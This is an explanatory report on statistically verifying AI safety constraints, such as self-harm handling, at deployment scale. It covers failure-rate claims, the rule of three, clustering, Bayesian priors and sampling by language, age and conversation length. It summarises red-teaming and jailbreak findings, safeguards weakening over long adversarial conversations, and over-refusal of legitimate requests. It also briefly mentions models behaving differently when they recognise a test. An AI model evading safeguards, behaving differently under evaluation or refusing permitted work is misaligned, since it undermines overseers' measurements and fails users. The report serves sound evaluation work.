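# Verifying AI safety constraints at deployment scale

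## Safety constraints and how they are tested before release

A safety constraint is a rule about what an AI system must or must not do in a given kind of situation. For example, a chatbot must not explain how to build a bomb, and it must respond safely to a user in crisis. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by operating software as well as writing replies, must not delete files or spend money without permission. Developers check these constraints before release, usually on thousands of test cases or with a small group of users. They then release the system to hundreds of millions of people, sometimes more. Verifying a constraint at deployment scale means finding out whether it still holds with that many users and how often it fails.

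OpenAI's ChatGPT has at least two constraints for conversations about self-harm: a prohibition on giving instructions for it, and a duty to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to help. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), that help is the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and a directory of helplines elsewhere. If a user expresses suicidal intent and the model replies only "I can't help with that", it satisfies the prohibition but breaks the duty, because it hasn't directed the user to help.

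### How developers enforce a constraint

Developers build in most safety constraints during training. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. The older method, the hard refusal, trained a model to answer or decline depending on whether the user seemed to mean harm. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe completions, which depend on whether the reply itself is safe, whatever the user intends. If a user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, a model trained this way might leave out the amount, explain that any overdose is an emergency even without symptoms, and give the phone number for poison control.

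Developers also use classifiers, which are separate models that score text, images or audio for signs of a particular harm. They can run on what the user sends, what the model writes, or both. When ChatGPT's classifiers identify a reply that goes against the model's safety training, the system blocks it, with stricter protection for minors and people who have not logged in. Trained refusals and classifiers together make up the refusal layer, the parts of a system that decline or block a request.

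Developers also use other controls around that layer. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the conversation. The model should prioritize these instructions over anything the user types, but users do try to talk it out of following them. Routing sends a conversation to a different model. In October 2025, OpenAI described a router that sends exchanges showing acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Human reviewers at OpenAI also look at conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and they can ban the account or refer an imminent threat to the police. As of August 2025, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

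The simplest control on an agent is to remove its means of breaking a constraint. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes an agent whose terminal for running code has only limited network access. An agent can break a constraint without writing anything objectionable, so the tests have to cover what it did as well as its final message.

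OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short, common exchanges and that parts of the safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI's classifiers have also let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated its severity too low.

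### Constraint failures and over-refusal

A constraint failure is an output or action that breaks a constraint. The opposite mistake, over-refusal, is refusing a legitimate request. For example, a system might refuse to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a sedative, or to tell a father what the marks on his daughter's arm might mean.

A classifier gives each reply a score, and someone has to choose the score above which the system blocks it. Reducing the number of missed failures can therefore increase the number of harmless replies blocked, and vice versa. Suppose that 100 replies in a million break the self-harm constraint. At a lenient setting, the classifier stops 70 of them and also blocks 500 harmless replies. At a strict setting, it stops 95 and blocks 6,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. Because harmless replies far outnumber harmful ones, stopping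 the last few failures means blocking many more harmless replies, in this example 220 for each extra failure stopped.

Developers sometimes accept more disruption to benign users in order to block more misuse. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it deliberately started with strict safeguards against misuse for hacking, intending to loosen them later. It reported that they blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It also acknowledged that they could get in the way of benign users, and it gave those users a button to retry the request on a less capable model.

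Moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other, but a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Some of the tests behind the card cover conversations about self-harm in which the user's intent is clear only from the whole exchange. A filter that judged each message separately would have to block many innocent messages to catch these cases. A low count of constraint failures therefore means little without the over-refusal figure, since a system that refused every request would never give out self-harm instructions.

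### The usual checks before release

A candidate model is one that a developer is considering for release. Before release, it goes through several kinds of test, all small in scale compared with deployment. This report calls any such test a pilot.

Developers mainly test safety constraints with a fixed test set, a stored collection of prompts or conversations that they run through each new model. A grader then labels each output as a failure or not. The grader may be a person, a classifier or, most often now, another language model. The failure rate is the number of constraint failures divided by the number of turns, conversations or other stated units of use. A turn is one reply by the assistant, so a thirty-turn conversation with one bad reply has a failure rate of one in thirty by turns and one in one by conversations.

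Fixed test sets are good for comparing versions of a model because every version gets the same questions. They are a poor guide to how often failures happen in ordinary use, as OpenAI acknowledges. The main set in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT's models, consists of hard conversations drawn from real use, chosen because existing models did not handle them well. OpenAI also runs the set with the surrounding safeguards switched off, to see how the model behaves alone. A score of 0.934 on self-harm in this set therefore does not mean that ChatGPT mishandles one in fifteen self-harm conversations in ordinary use.

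A fixed test set also covers only the cases its designers thought to include. In October 2025, two months after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI created new test sets for sensitive conversations and ran them on the version already in use. OpenAI reported that this August version scored 0.273 on mental health, compared with 0.926 for the October update. The gap probably overstates the change in ordinary conversations, because OpenAI tends to build such sets from cases its current models get wrong, which lowers the older model's score. Even so, the public had been using a model with a serious weakness in this area for weeks before the test that measured it existed.

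In red-teaming, people or, increasingly, other models try to talk the candidate model into breaking its constraints, changing tactics as it answers. A successful attempt is called a jailbreak. For the Astra card, OpenAI gave its automated attackers several attempts and counted the model as successful only if it withstood all of them. It also used attackers that had played no part in the model's training, so the model could not pass just by having practiced against them. Red-teaming is the best of these methods for showing that a failure is possible, but it does not measure how often ordinary users will encounter one, since they are not trying to cause it.

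Experts help define what a good reply looks like. A language model can grade ten thousand replies overnight, but people must first decide whether a warm answer that omits a crisis hotline counts as a failure. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health specialists on its October 2025 update. Selected outsiders can similarly judge the whole product by using it. At the request of the US government, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners before the general release and continued testing in the meantime. These partners can report what puzzles or alarms them, but they are few and hardly representative of the public.

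The last test is the A/B test, in which a small share of real users get the new model while the rest keep the old one, and the developer compares the two groups. It shows how the model behaves with real users, few of whom are thinking about tests. But it usually runs briefly, and it detects only what the developer chose to measure. Small A/B tests of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o revealed no problem, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

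These methods can give different results for the same constraint in the same model. On the fixed self-harm set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934, about the same as the 0.937 of the model it was replacing. OpenAI also ran long conversations with simulated users who were written to be difficult and who reacted to the model's replies. In those conversations, the share of acceptable replies on self-harm fell from 0.967 to 0.901, so the share of bad replies tripled. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in live experiments, and it released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The published scores fit two explanations. The simulated users may have been harsher than real ones, in which case the drop matters little, or the weakness may appear only in long and unusual conversations, too few of which occurred in the live experiments.

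### Three gaps between a pilot and deployment

The most obvious difference between pre-release testing and deployment is the number of trials. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each received one reply a week, a failure rate of one per million turns would produce about 1,200 failures a week. A pilot of 10,000 turns at the same rate would have about a 1% chance of showing any. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a smaller service with a million queries a day, where a one-in-a-million failure occurs about once a day.

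A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same question safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. Most safety tests include each question only once or a few times, which Angell and colleagues warn can create false confidence. Most serious failures occur in the tail of a distribution, the rare cases at its extreme, whether these are strange inputs or unlucky outputs.

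A larger pilot would provide more data, but it would also need a wider range of users, because production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that a released system handles, is far more mixed than most tests. More than half of ChatGPT's active adult users mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the fastest growth in their share of users since 2023. For the self-harm constraint, a test in English can confirm that the model gives an American the right number to call, but not that a user in Tashkent gets one that works, or that the model recognizes suicidal intent in Uzbek at all.

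In the August 2026 tests, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning effort it offers because most people use the model that way. That is sensible for the typical case, but it leaves the higher settings less examined. Statisticians divide mixed populations into strata, then sample and report each one separately. For AI use, a stratum might be one language, one age group or very long conversations. Without strata, a constraint can fail badly for a small group while the overall failure rate barely changes.

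A pilot also cannot sample changes that happen after it ends. People use a system differently once they are used to it. In a 0.1% sample of new accounts, OpenAI found that ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A two-week trial with new users would miss most of that change. Attackers also learn over time and share the methods that work.

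The system also keeps changing. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August. It updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on October 7, and its *Deployment safety* index lists another Luna update dated October 29. A result for one version is only indirect evidence about the next. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that these two models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Such a change can also affect the over-refusal rate, so both jailbreak resistance and over-refusal need to be measured again. A model may also behave differently in tests than in deployment if it recognizes that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

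## Stating the failure rate to be verified and the number of trials it takes

No test can verify the statement "the model refuses to give instructions for suicide", because one bad reply among billions would make it false. A developer can instead verify an exact claim about how often the model fails. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) lists what such a claim must specify for ordinary software: a program, the mix of inputs it receives in use, a property that each output either has or lacks, a margin of error and a level of confidence.

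Their example is an aircraft system that sometimes warns the pilot about rising ground too late. One late warning in testing proves that the fault exists, but the certifying authority also needs to know how often the dangerous combination of altitude, descent and terrain occurs across the fleet. Similarly, a successful jailbreak proves that a safety constraint can fail, but not how often the conditions for that failure occur in deployment.

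For an AI system, the claim has five parts: the event that counts as a failure, the unit of use, the population of uses, the tolerated rate and the confidence. A complete claim might be "With 95% confidence, at most 1 in 100,000 assistant turns in ordinary use contains instructions for suicide."

### The parts of the claim

The event has to be narrow enough that competent people agree on whether it happened. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced the October update to GPT-5, reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious distress. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If experts disagree about one reply in four, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has no clear meaning. Graders can fairly reliably count replies that state a lethal dose, but not replies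 that lack empathy.

Engineers had to choose a unit for failure rates long before chatbots. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that flight-control software is most likely to cause an accident at takeoff or landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. For a chatbot, the choice is usually between turns, conversations and user-weeks (one person's use over one week). At 1 failure per 100,000 turns, someone who gets 20 replies a week has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of seeing a failure that week, if failures are spread evenly. If failures cluster in long conversations, the rate per turn can be the same even though most users will never see a failure and a few will see several.

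The choice of population can change the failure rate even more. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in every 100,000, contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a model gives suicide instructions once per 100,000 turns, and only in reply to such messages, its failure rate is 0.001% across all turns but 2% across the turns where the constraint matters. Both figures are correct, but the public can learn very little from either unless the developer states which turns it covers.

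The tolerated failure rate should follow from the number of failures people will accept. Aviation regulators take this approach and ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. A chatbot that writes 10 million replies a day and fails once per 100,000 replies produces about 100 failures a day. If the developer will accept only one a day, it has to claim and verify a rate of 1 in 10 million.

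### Hard test cases and ordinary use

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement gave two figures about suicide that are easy to combine by mistake. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated graders scored the updated model 91% compliant with OpenAI's desired behavior, up from 77% for the August version. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

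The 9% failure rate, like OpenAI's other test-set scores, comes from deliberately hard conversations. Out of a million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 suicidal users, and applying the 9% to them would give 135 people harmed each week. That calculation treats every suicidal user as one of the hardest cases.

The units don't match either. The 0.15% is a share of users in a week, while the 9% is a share of test conversations, and one person in crisis may have many conversations in a week. A non-compliant reply also doesn't necessarily cause harm. OpenAI graded replies on several conditions at once, so a kind and sensible reply could fail for one omission. Whether anyone was hurt depends on what the user did next, which neither figure measures. The 0.15% is also uncertain, since OpenAI says that small differences in how it detects such rare conversations can noticeably change the estimate. The true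 number of harms could therefore be lower or higher than 135.

Estimating the number of bad replies in ordinary use requires the failure rate in ordinary conversations about suicide. OpenAI published only the change in that rate, an estimated fall of 65%, which could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

The hard test cases are an unreliable guide even to the size of an improvement. On the suicide and self-harm test set, the share of bad replies fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%, close to the 65% drop that OpenAI estimated for live traffic. On the mental health test set, where the August version had done badly, the share fell by about 90%, but the estimated drop for live traffic was again 65%, so that set overstated the improvement for users.

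### The rule of three

Suppose a developer tests the model on ordinary turns and finds no failures. The result doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does put a ceiling on it. If each turn is an independent trial with the same probability p of failure, the probability of seeing no failures in n turns is (1 − p)ⁿ. The ceiling is the value of p at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time:

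(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statisticians' rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce no failures. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that this particular model's rate is below 3/n. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how likely the model was to be safe before the test.

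The rule has been in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave a well-known account of it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells their example. An established contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 people. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients and see no reactions. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old agent.

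A pilot of an AI model has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 turns. A pilot of 10,000 turns has only a 9.5% chance of finding a failure. After release, at 10 million turns a day, the model will fail about 100 times a day. For several test sizes, the table gives the upper limit on the failure rate that a test with no failures supports, and the number of daily failures that could still occur at that limit.

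| Turns tested without a failure | Ceiling on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Possible failures a day at 10 million turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 per 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 per 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 per 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.1 per 100,000 | 10 |

To support the claim of at most 1 failure per 100,000 turns, the developer needs about 300,000 turns without a failure. Some good models can miss this standard. A model that fails once per million turns, ten times better than the claim requires, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 turns. The developer can plan for this by deciding in advance to allow one or two failures and running a longer test. Supporting the same claim takes about 474,000 turns with one failure and about 630,000 with two.

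The rule also assumes that the developer would have noticed any failure that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. For an AI model, noticing failures depends on the grader, and if it catches only half of them, the ceiling on the failure rate doubles.

Most ordinary turns are also irrelevant to the constraint. By OpenAI's estimate, 300,000 of them would include only about 150 replies to messages with signs of suicidal thoughts. A developer that could identify such messages could test a random sample of 150 instead of 300,000 ordinary turns and get a ceiling of 2% for that group, equivalent to 1 in 100,000 overall. But this works only if the developer finds all the relevant messages and the model never gives suicide instructions anywhere else. The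 messages that a search misses are likely to be the indirect ones, which the model may handle worst.

Within a subgroup, the rule applies only to that subgroup's trials. Drug companies use it this way for patients of a particular age or sex. If 1% of the 300,000 turns are in Uzbek, the test supports a ceiling on the failure rate of only 1 in 1,000 for Uzbek speakers.

### Why repeated turns count for less

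The rule of three treats every turn as a separate piece of evidence, but turns from the same person tend to be alike. Someone who writes about football for 20 turns gives the model little opportunity to break a self-harm constraint. Someone in a long crisis conversation may give it 20 opportunities, and if the model has already gone wrong once, it may well continue in the same way. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the value of a sample:

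design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here, m is the number of turns from each user, and r is the correlation between two turns from the same user. When failures are rare, r is roughly the probability that one of a user's turns fails given that another has. If r is 0, a user's turns are no more alike than turns from different users. If r is 1, they all pass or all fail together, so 20 turns provide no more information than one.

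If 300,000 turns come from 15,000 users, with 20 turns each, and r is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The turns are then equivalent to about 103,000 independent trials (300,000 divided by 2.9). The ceiling rises from 1 to 2.9 failures per 100,000 turns, and the developer would need about 870,000 turns, still at 20 per user, to bring it back down to 1. Recruiting more users and taking fewer turns from each would be much more effective.

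The developer can't estimate r from a test without failures, because there are no failures to compare. It has to estimate r from earlier models or from milder failures, or avoid needing r by counting users instead of turns. If none of the 15,000 users saw a failure, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 1 in 5,000 for the share of users who would see at least one failure over 20 turns. This is a weaker claim, but it requires no assumption about how similar one user's turns are.

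The same adjustment applies when a developer asks a model the same question many times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) compared models on about 90 safety prompts. Some models scored similarly when they answered each prompt three times but had substantially different failure rates when they answered many more times. Repetition is therefore valuable for finding out how a model handles those 90 prompts, but much less useful for learning about prompts outside the set. If a developer runs 1,000 prompts 300 times each and r is 0.1, the 300,000 answers are worth about 9,700 independent trials as evidence about prompts in general. Broadwater's calculations treat repeated answers as independent, and he acknowledges that this may make the results look more certain than they are.

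### The limits of testing

Engineers who work on aircraft, reactors and cars have argued for decades that testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. The best-known calculation, in Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), is about self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. This figure comes from the formula behind the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

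That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". But the difficulty depends on how rare the event is. Reported crashes are far more common than deaths, and showing that a car crashes no more often than people do would take only 1.6 million miles without a crash, which the fleet could drive in about a month.

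Littlewood and Strigini had made the general argument in 1993. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for some time without failing. Under one standard way of representing complete ignorance, the probability that the program survives a further time t after running for time t₀ is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must first watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

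Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty, because the faults that appear first tend to be the frequent ones. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, engineers had run the software for 22 times its average time between failures by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so engineers can't assume that evidence from before the fix still applies.

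Testing a chatbot is much cheaper than driving a car, so this argument is weaker against moderate claims. A developer can easily generate 300,000 turns, and a service with 10 million turns a day produces that many in about 43 minutes. But verifying a limit of 1 failure per billion turns would take 3 billion turns without a failure, or 300 days of that service's entire traffic, with a grader checking every reply. OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model far more often than that, so the evidence would be out of date long before it was complete.

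In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed their argument two decades later and thought it still held. They noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that the main doubt was now often whether the simulation and the program judging its results could be trusted. AI developers are in a similar position. They can run ten million simulated conversations, but if the simulated users don't behave like real ones, the rule of three gives a precise upper limit only on the failure rate with simulated users, which may differ from the rate with real ones.

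### Using evidence about design

Engineers usually know something about how a system was built, how its predecessors performed and which parts they can check by other means. Bayesian statisticians express this knowledge as a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate is before the test, and then update it with the test results.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used a prior to respond to the RAND calculation. Their method requires only one prior belief, which is how confident the engineers are, before road testing, that the car meets a much stricter goal, such as being 100 times safer than a human driver. They assume the worst about everything else. If the car misses the claimed rate, they assume it misses by the smallest possible margin, because that is the hardest miss to detect by testing.

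Engineers with 90% prior confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident, compared with RAND's 275 million. Their odds start at 9 to 1 in favor of the car and need to reach 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double them. With 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1 against the car, so the test must multiply the odds in its favor by 171, and the distance rises to 476 million miles.

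The same formula works for the chatbot. Suppose the claim is at most 1 failure in 100,000 turns, and the stricter goal is 1 in 10 million. A developer needs about 75,000 turns without a failure if it starts out 90% confident of having met the goal, and about 520,000 if it starts out only 10% confident. If failures occur, the method can require many more trials than ordinary statistics. In an example with 43 deaths, the cars needed 79 billion miles, about sixteen times as many as with RAND's approach.

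The 90% is hard to justify, and Zhao and colleagues call this an unsolved problem for the safety levels that people want from self-driving cars. A developer's record supports less confidence than one might think. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a developer would need eight previous models that had all met the goal of 1 in 10 million, and showing this would take about 30 million turns without a failure for each model. The new model would also have to resemble the old ones in whatever made them safe. A newer model can be worse in this respect, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol became easier to jailbreak.

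A prior that looks modest can have a large effect. In the contrast-agent example, Winkler and colleagues started from the old agent's known risk of 0.15% and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. With no reactions in 167 patients, this prior lowered the ceiling from 1.8% to 0.11%, although it carried only as much weight as observing 28 patients. They also tried several priors that statisticians regard as neutral, which gave ceilings from almost zero to 1.8%. With so few data, the ceiling depends largely on the choice of prior. A developer that reports such a result should publish the prior and show how the ceiling changes under a more pessimistic one.

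Evidence about design is most convincing for parts simple enough to check completely. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest a separate safety system that can stop the vehicle without using machine learning. Ray and Thakkar apply a similar idea to ordinary programs, proving what they can and testing only the rest. In their small example, a proof covers 99.43% of inputs, so every test can go to the remaining 0.57%, where each run is 176 times as informative as a run on a random input. Engineers could use this approach on the conventional code that controls an AI agent's permissions. If they prove that this code never lets the agent spend money without approval, they don't have to estimate how often the model would try. They can't do the same for trained refusals, because nobody can inspect a model and prove that it will refuse every request of a certain kind.

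Developers can also put several imperfect safeguards in a row. British nuclear regulators used a version of this approach in the early 1990s. They allowed engineers to assume no better than 1 failure per 10,000 demands from safety-critical software, however well it had been built, so a plant that needed a lower rate had to have separate protection as well. Multiplying the failure rates of such layers gives the combined rate only if the layers fail independently. In that case, if a model wrongly answers 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests and a classifier misses 1 in 100 bad replies, the combined rate is 1 in 100,000.

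This is correct only if the two layers fail independently, and Littlewood and Strigini give good reasons to doubt that they do. In experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same program, using the versions together improved reliability by much less than it would have if they had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every version. A dangerous request in an unfamiliar language or an elaborate code may likewise get past both the model and the classifier. If the classifier misses half of the replies that the model gets wrong, the combined failure rate is 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times the rate found by multiplying.

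## Sampling the differences between users, languages and settings

A low overall failure rate can hide a small group for whom the constraint often fails. Suppose a chatbot breaks a constraint once per million conversations in 99.9% of its traffic, and once per thousand in the other 0.1%. The small group might be people who write in Uzbek, or people who have been talking to the chatbot for hours. The overall rate is

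(0.999 × 1/1,000,000) + (0.001 × 1/1,000) ≈ 2 per million

Half of all failures happen in the small group's conversations, each of which is a thousand times as risky as anyone else's.

A pilot of 10,000 random conversations would contain about ten from this group and have only a 2% chance of finding any failure. A random sample would need 3 million conversations to include 3,000 from the group. If the developer draws 3,000 conversations from the group alone and finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per 1,000 on its failure rate. The true rate in this example is 1 per 1,000, so the test would have a 95% chance of finding a failure.

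This works only if the developer knows which groups to sample. Recent studies, most of which use deliberately hard prompts, show where constraints tend to be weak.

### Language and dialect

Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere jointly tested two models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and had people judge the replies. On average, 85% of one model's replies and 74% of the other's were acceptable, and no language was more than about 10% to 15% worse than English. But on jailbreak prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time.

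Japanese and Korean are widely used, so a developer that checked only rare languages for problems would have missed this. English wasn't always the safest language either. On privacy, one model scored about 8% lower in English than in its best language, and the other about 14% lower.

The institutes also tried a language model as the grader. Its labels differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common disagreement, the reply opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content, and the automated grader passed it. A grader that is worse in some languages can hide the differences the developer is looking for, so people need to check a sample of its labels in each language.

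*AfriGuard* (2026) had a similar problem with graders. Models refused few unsafe prompts in most of the ten African languages tested, and refused more of the same prompts in English translation. But a second grader found more refusals in the African languages than the first, perhaps partly because it could process long texts in full.

Good general performance in a language is weak evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests in it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compared 23 languages and found that models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with less training text. In most of these languages, the models' internal activity still showed whether a request was harmful, so the weak refusals seemed to come from a failure to use that information rather than a failure to understand the language.

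Over-refusal can also be concentrated in a few languages. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Each language had 400 replies, so there were about 16 refusals, 14 of them in those two languages.

### Simulated users and real ones

Developers often fill gaps in their samples with simulated users, but these may represent some groups better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete customer-service tasks, such as returning an order, with an agent built on GPT-4o. The researchers chose tasks on which the agent had succeeded half the time, on average, with simulated users. It succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States.

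The shortfall came almost entirely from Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time. With white speakers of Standard American English, it succeeded 50.6% of the time, about as often as with simulated users. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap between the two groups grew to 19 percentage points.

Simulation also gave inaccurate success rates for individual tasks. Real Americans succeeded 39% of the time on tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, and 31% of the time on tasks that failed all five times in simulation. Part of the second difference may be luck, since the researchers picked those tasks because they had failed every time.

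The study measured whether the agent completed its tasks, not whether it kept a safety constraint, and its older African American group had only 22 people, against a target of roughly 40. The results still give developers a reason to compare simulated and real users separately for each group. Simulated users can also make a model look worse than it is, as may have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse on self-harm with OpenAI's simulated users than it appeared to do in live experiments.

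### Age and mental distress

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about topics such as self-harm, medication and attachment to the chatbot. To isolate the effect of the teenager's behavior, the researchers ran each conversation to a decision point, such as the chatbot refusing a request, and then copied it. The teenager accepted the refusal in one copy and pushed back in another.

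Without a system prompt, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria that applied. With a prompt saying that the user was aged 13 to 17 and explaining how to treat teenagers, they failed 24.9%. These figures count a criterion as failed if the chatbot broke it in any version of a scenario, so they are higher than the rate in a single conversation. In the versions where the teenager accepted an offer of outside help, the rates were 19.9% without the prompt and 12.7% with it.

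The average improvement is misleading about suicide risk. The prompt cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without it. Without the prompt, failures on mental health diagnosis and on help with substance misuse each rose by about 12 percentage points when teenagers pushed back.

In August 2025, OpenAI described additional safeguards for users it knows to be under 18. A teenager whose age the system doesn't know may not get them. Tests with a teen-specific prompt don't cover teenagers using the adult settings, so the developer needs to sample both.

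Whether a model fails users in distress also depends on the exact constraint. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined 2,550 conversations in which a user with suicidal thoughts turned down help and later changed the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro suggested outside help again in 1.3% of its conversations, compared with 99.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But after the change of subject, Gemini asked whether the user was safe in only 0.7% of its replies, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini would therefore meet a requirement to refer users to help far more often than a requirement to check on their safety.

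Reports from real teenagers are harder to interpret. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% of whom said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Younger adolescents reported this more often. Researchers can't calculate a failure rate from these answers without the conversations, but the age difference is a good reason to sample younger teenagers separately.

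### Long conversations and memory

OpenAI warned that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations but gave no figures. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured this effect in three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful requests, about medical treatment or weapons. A classifier judged 85% to 100% of the models' first replies safe. The share fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply, and to between 15% and 44% by the 51st.

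Salmani and Lewis relied on a single classifier and two prompts, and their figures describe determined users in long conversations. Few real users are that relentless, and length alone may do less damage. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports a test of a safety system built for mental health conversations, with no significant decline in performance between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18. But 18 turns isn't very long, and a small test can easily miss a real decline.

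*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) found that conversation history made some models less safe with delusional users and others safer. A short test would therefore make some models look safer than they are and others less safe. A developer can't correct for this by subtracting a standard amount from its short-conversation score, so it has to test long conversations with its own model.

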